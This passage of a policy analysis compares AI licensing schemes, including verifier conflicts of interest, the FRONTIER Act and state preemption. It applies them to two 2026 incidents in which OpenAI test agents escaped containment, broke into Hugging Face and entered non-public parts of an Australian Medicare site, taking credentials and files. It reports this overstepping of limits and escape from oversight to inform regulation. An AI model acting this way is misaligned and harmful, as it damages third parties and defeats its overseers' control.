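Each developer would choose, hire and presumably pay its own verifier. The bill expressly allows a developer to pay the auditor who conducts the separate yearly check, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers and require them to disclose their funding sources.

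A verifier paid a flat fee still has a conflict of interest, because the developer can hire someone else next year. Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years, for a total of $100 million. If a critical report carries a 30% chance of losing the client, it costs the verifier $30 million on average. If approving a weak safety plan carries a 2% chance of losing a license worth $500 million to the verifier, approval costs $10 million on average, so the verifier makes more money by approving the plan.

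If the government assigned verifiers to developers and paid them from a common fund, a verifier could criticize a developer without losing a client, and the $10 million threat could be enough. The bill already charges large developers a fee to fund registration, and Congress could add another for verification. Assignment would reduce the competition that Fathom values, since verifiers could no longer win clients with better tests, but they could still compete for assignments if the government judged their work.

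Few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years, so the market for verifiers would be small. If six developers hired three verifiers, each verifier would have two clients on average and could lose half its income if one left. Revoking a verifier's license would leave two developers looking for a replacement, so the government might be as reluctant to punish a verifier as California's DMV was to suspend Cruise. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the verifiers' independence.

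Verifiers also need staff who understand frontier models, and most people who do have worked for frontier developers or may want to. The Under Secretary could make them wait a year or two before joining a company they had assessed. A long wait would protect their independence but make these jobs harder to fill.

### State auditors and the fight over preemption

States had begun to create their own systems of outside checks. California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations, and its AB 1405 concerns AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315 imposes an auditing requirement on frontier developers. The Los Angeles Times reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order in September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

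If a state recognizes auditors but doesn't require audits, a careful developer can use a favorable report to reassure customers or insurers, while a careless developer, which is more likely to hurt somebody, can skip the audit. A requirement covers both, but a developer that must buy an audit has more reason to look for a lenient auditor, so the state also has to supervise the auditors.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office names three state frontier safety laws as targets, Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. States could still regulate how people use AI and decide which systems their own agencies buy. California could therefore require a state contractor to use a recognized auditor even if it could not require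 every developer to hire one.

The FRONTIER Act would also preserve state laws that apply to everyone, so a person injured by a model could probably still sue for negligence. But the bill would not require the developer to insure against the claim.

Developers prefer one national rule to a different audit in every state, which could waste money and take staff away from safety work. But states can test different approaches. If a federal law displaced state laws before the first verifier had a license, then for a year or more nobody would have to check whether a developer's safety plan was good enough.

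Trahan was trying to change this in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so Illinois could keep any stricter audit requirement. The new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

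These changes would make the bill more useful to people outside the companies, depending on which incidents it adds. They may also reduce Republican support for it. Obernolte had not agreed to them by December 1, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

### Other proposals in Congress

Opponents blocked a bill for an AI Safety Board in September. Senators were also discussing a duty of care, which would oblige developers to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Developers would not need permission to release a model, and the duty would matter mainly after something went wrong. If Congress let injured people enforce it, a shopkeeper could sue over a deleted customer list even if the loss was small. The shopkeeper would still have to identify the responsible company, and the company would have to be able to pay.

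In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Beyer also became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members from both parties. The caucus cannot issue binding orders, but it plans to help write bills and to investigate when an AI system malfunctions, so that Congress does not have to rely entirely on the developer's account.

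A roadmap from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, calls for mandatory incident reports, a government power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models, and liability rules. Neither of the two main bills offers this combination. Together, these measures could provide notice, prevention and compensation without requiring every frontier developer to hold a license. The Stop Rogue AI Act would produce guidance on identifying agents, which could make incident reports and lawsuits easier by helping victims trace an agent to its operator.

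### Congress in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. Lau and colleagues report majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors of the ban and the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce them.

In September, Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a package that might include it. That timetable assumed a Republican House and two sponsors who agreed on the text. The day after the election, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the ban in the House, called on her party to put a pause on advanced AI at the top of its agenda on its first day in control. Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats may not support the ban.

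Democrats could not pass a licensing bill alone, even if they were united. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so with 56 seats they would need at least four Republicans. President Trump opposes strict federal oversight, and his June executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats, with 259 House seats, would need 31 Republicans there and 11 in the Senate.

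A narrower bill has a better chance of passing. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said in September that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Because the companies that signed the White House accord have already promised to hire outside auditors, a law requiring audits would burden them less than one requiring permission to train, but it might also change their behavior less.

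The Democrats also had not decided who would write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as leader on December 1, had not taken a position on a joint House-Senate committee.

States may act before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. The July version of the FRONTIER Act could have made any new state rules on auditing frontier developers short-lived, but Trahan's revision would keep the strictest of them in force alongside the federal law.

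## The schemes compared on two incidents of 2026

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into computers belonging to an Australian government agency and to Hugging Face. Enough is known about both incidents to apply the licensing schemes to them. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents. In each case, OpenAI used the main model only internally, and some schemes apply only when a model is made available to the public.

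### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computers. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability, and tried to keep the agents off the internet. On July 8 some of them reached the internet anyway. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help with their tasks, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke in.

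The agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials for its internal services, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also harmed other third parties by acting through the accounts of Hugging Face's users, taking a private file from a user's account, and copying rows from a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

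Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether the attack had affected its data. On July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its own agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, which was how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

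OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On May 26, an internal team saw agents communicating in an unexpected way and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, on-call staff traced a security alert to another test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. They took the system offline, fixed the flaws they had found, and resumed the tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

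After the attack, OpenAI ended that series of tests, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the main model. It also asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved, but the assignment covered only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It therefore left out the warnings in May and June.

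### The Medicare portal, June 2026

The Australian break-in happened first but came to light later. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI model was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions. It was supposed to use published statistics but got into non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The agency Services Australia runs the site. OpenAI said the model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model did not reach patients' records. OpenAI called it experimental and had no plans to release it.

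OpenAI found the break-in only when it reviewed old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that the company's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the break-in, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office first heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

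OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In the email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company later said the model had retrieved some. OpenAI may not have known this when it wrote the email. The government had missed the intrusion too, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

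Services Australia had to confirm the flaw, repair it and check for further damage. OpenAI's models had also looked for data at three other public bodies, though the material they downloaded from one appears to have been public already. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its response.

OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. That may be an overstatement, because Australia already prohibits computer intrusions. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether anyone committed one.

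The government ordered a review and on November 10 accepted all 18 of its recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. Albanese also promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

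### Models that nobody planned to release

A law requiring approval before release would not have covered the main model in either incident, because OpenAI did not intend to release either one. China's filing rules don't cover such models either, and Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would only have let officials test them.

A government can approve a model for release and still miss the danger, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack. The Trump administration approved the model's broad release on July 8, the same day agents in OpenAI's tests began to reach the internet. Customers were to get a version with safeguards, but the copies in the tests ran with fewer. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

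Release approval could even add to the risk. To decide whether a model is safe to release, a regulator needs to know the worst it can do, and developers find that out by running it with safeguards off, as OpenAI was doing in July. Each test the law requires gives agents another chance to escape. A release law would therefore need rules for the tests, including who watches the agents and who must stop them.

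Australia may use a different trigger. Its review recommends considering an offense for a company whose model does harm if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Bot Mutiny describes an offense that would apply whether or not the model had been released. Prosecutors could cite the warnings of May and June as evidence that OpenAI should have done more before the Hugging Face attack. But they could act only after the harm, whereas a license to train a model or use it internally could impose conditions beforehand.

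### A license to train

A training license such as Salvador's would probably have covered both models, and OpenAI would have held it. The company describes the main model in the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but does not say how much computation was used to train it. The law would also have to specify which computation counts. A small amount of extra training can change how an existing model behaves, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. If only the extra computation counted, a dangerous variant of a licensed model might need no license of its own.

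The strongest evidence against OpenAI would be the early warnings it had. If its license had required it to report unauthorized internet access within 72 hours, the regulator would have known about the May 26 incident by May 29, three weeks before the Medicare break-in and six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials might then have prevented both by making OpenAI keep its unreleased models off the internet until it could control them.

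This is easier to see in hindsight. Officials might receive hundreds of reports like that one, most of them about harmless oddities. OpenAI's own staff examined the June 27 alert and let the test continue. Officials would probably know less than the staff did, but they would have different incentives, because OpenAI alone bore the losses from interrupting its tests, while much of the harm from an escape fell on people outside the company.

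A license would have to set conditions for classes of runs, such as which models may use the internet and how quickly staff must respond to an alert, because a regulator could not approve each run separately. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack covered billions of runs, and an official who spent one second on each of a billion runs would need almost 32 years.

OpenAI could have lost its license as early as May under ControlAI's proposed ban on systems that break out of their designated environment. But such a severe penalty for every escape would give developers a reason not to look for escapes. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in by searching its own records, before anyone in Australia had noticed it. The Australian review suggests exploring protections for developers who report promptly. These protections would weaken the threat of punishment for an accident, but they should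 not cover a company that hides one.

### A permit to operate agents

California's permits for driverless cars apply to public roads. If a law treated the internet like a public road, OpenAI would have needed a permit for the agent that researched medicine spending, because the company meant it to search public websites. The permit could have limited the agent to published pages, as a robotaxi's permit limits it to certain roads. The agent would have broken that limit when it retrieved internal files and wrote new ones.

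The Hugging Face tests were more like driving on a private track. OpenAI could have argued that it needed no permit because it meant to keep the agents isolated. Once the agents got out, they were on the public road, and a regulator could have suspended the permit OpenAI held for its other agents. The regulator could also have let OpenAI continue isolated work while barring its unreleased models from the internet.

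The email to Services Australia might also have put the permit at risk, as Cruise's incomplete account of its crash did. But Cruise had the full video when it met officials. A regulator would have to find out what OpenAI knew on September 10 before treating its mistake about credentials as concealment.

An operator's permit is the scheme most likely to have compensated the third parties, if it kept California's insurance condition. The $5 million required by California's first testing rules might cover an investigation and new credentials for a company like Hugging Face. But insurers would first have to agree to cover break-ins by agents, and that risk is harder to price than car crashes.

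### An engineer's license

OpenAI could have claimed the research exemption in Sharma's license for AI engineers, because it kept the main models for internal use. If the license did apply, the engineer most at risk would probably be whoever approved restarting the tests on July 7, two days after staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system.

That engineer would have a reasonable defense, because the team had fixed the flaws it found and the agents then used a previously unknown one. OpenAI also says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood how significant the agents' communication was. If each person knew only some of the facts, a board could easily punish the on-call employee who misjudged the June 27 alert and miss the managers who failed to connect the warnings.

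In the Australian case it is harder to find an engineer to discipline. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed the break-in for almost two months. Security staff or lawyers, who would not need an AI engineer's license, might then have decided when to tell Services Australia and where to send the email. The agency would have received nothing from the license unless a court held a licensed engineer liable and the engineer's insurer paid.

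### A register of agents

Under Blycha and colleagues' scheme, OpenAI would have been the registered company, but the agents would have had no reason to present a registration number because they got into Hugging Face through other people's accounts. OpenAI says that one of its server names turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, so ordinary evidence helped link the agents to the company, as a register is meant to do.

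The Medicare website, which let the public query its statistics, could have asked agents for a registration number, but an agent that ignored the request would have looked like any other visitor. A number in the website's logs would have helped only if someone had checked them, and Services Australia did not know that anything had happened. OpenAI could have lost its registration because its agent exceeded the powers it had been given, but deregistration would not have alerted Services Australia to the flaw.

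### Licensed verifiers and the power to suspend a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the license at stake would have belonged to the organization that verified OpenAI's safety plan, but no such organization held a license in 2026. A licensed verifier would have had access to the May and June records that were outside METR and Redwood's assignment, and it could have lost its license for failing to report the warnings in them.

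The agents' first known attempt to reach outside resources came on May 8, and the Hugging Face attack ended on July 13, so the whole sequence could have fallen between two of the verifier's six-monthly reports. A verifier would need live access to serious alerts to intervene in time.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, but verifiers could not. The secretary could do so only for an imminent catastrophic risk, and the reported harm from both break-ins fell far short of the bill's definition of a catastrophe. The secretary could still have argued that agents able to break into a well-defended company might soon attack a hospital or a power grid. But OpenAI was already stopping the tests by the time the government could have heard about the Hugging Face attack, so an order would mainly have kept OpenAI from restarting them.

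The bill's 72-hour reporting deadline could have changed the Australian case more. If OpenAI had recognized the break-in as a reportable loss of control on August 12, its report would have been due by August 15, which was 26 days before the company emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to an official in Washington with no duty to pass it on to the Australian government.

A deadline would also not shorten the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, almost two-thirds of the delay. Better monitoring can shorten that period. OpenAI told Australian lawmakers that it now monitors models in real time during tests and had since reported another unauthorized access to New South Wales within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). It also said it would support mandatory disclosure. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje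 dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that, for now, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose.

### The schemes side by side

In the table, L marks a term from legal text, either California's driverless car regulations or the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026. P marks a term from a published proposal that is not legal text, and I marks an inference. The California row describes rules for cars, so applying any of them to agents is also an inference.

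| Scheme | Holder | Trigger | Conduct that costs the license | Who decides | What third parties get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner license (Sharma) | Individual engineer (P) | Building commercial AI products (P) | Breaking technical or ethical standards (P) | Licensing board, perhaps with the FTC (P) | A claim on the engineer's insurance, if a court finds malpractice (I) |
| Driverless car permit (California) | Manufacturer (L) | Driving autonomously on public roads (L) | Creating an imminent hazard, misleading the agency or letting insurance lapse (L) | DMV (L) | A company that must be able to pay for injuries (L) |
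| Training license (Salvador) | Developer (P) | Training above 10^26 FLOP, or an unusual design (P) | Ignoring warnings or hiding incidents (I) | Federal AI regulator (P) | Prevention (I) |
| Pre-release approval (Belfield's last stage) | Developer, for each model (P) | Release (P) | Failing the required tests (I) | Regulator (P) | Prevention, but not from internal models (I) |
| Agent registration (Blycha and colleagues) | Person or company behind the agent (P) | Seeking access to an organization that requires registration (P) | Exceeding the agent's registered powers (I) | Whoever runs the register (I) | The operator's name, if the agent identifies itself (I) |
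| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Verification organization (L) | A very large developer must hire one (L) | Misleading the government, losing independence or missing inadequate protections (L) | Under Secretary for the verifier, Secretary of Commerce for the model (L) | Prevention, but no direct notice or insurance (I) |

Responsibility is easier to assign in these two cases than it often will be, because OpenAI was both developer and operator. If a customer had rented GPT-5.6 Sol and given it the same research task, OpenAI would still have held the training license, but the customer would have needed the operator's permit and the registration. Services Australia might then have had to rely on the customer to notice the break-in, and a small business is unlikely to search months of its agents' records for harm to somebody else.
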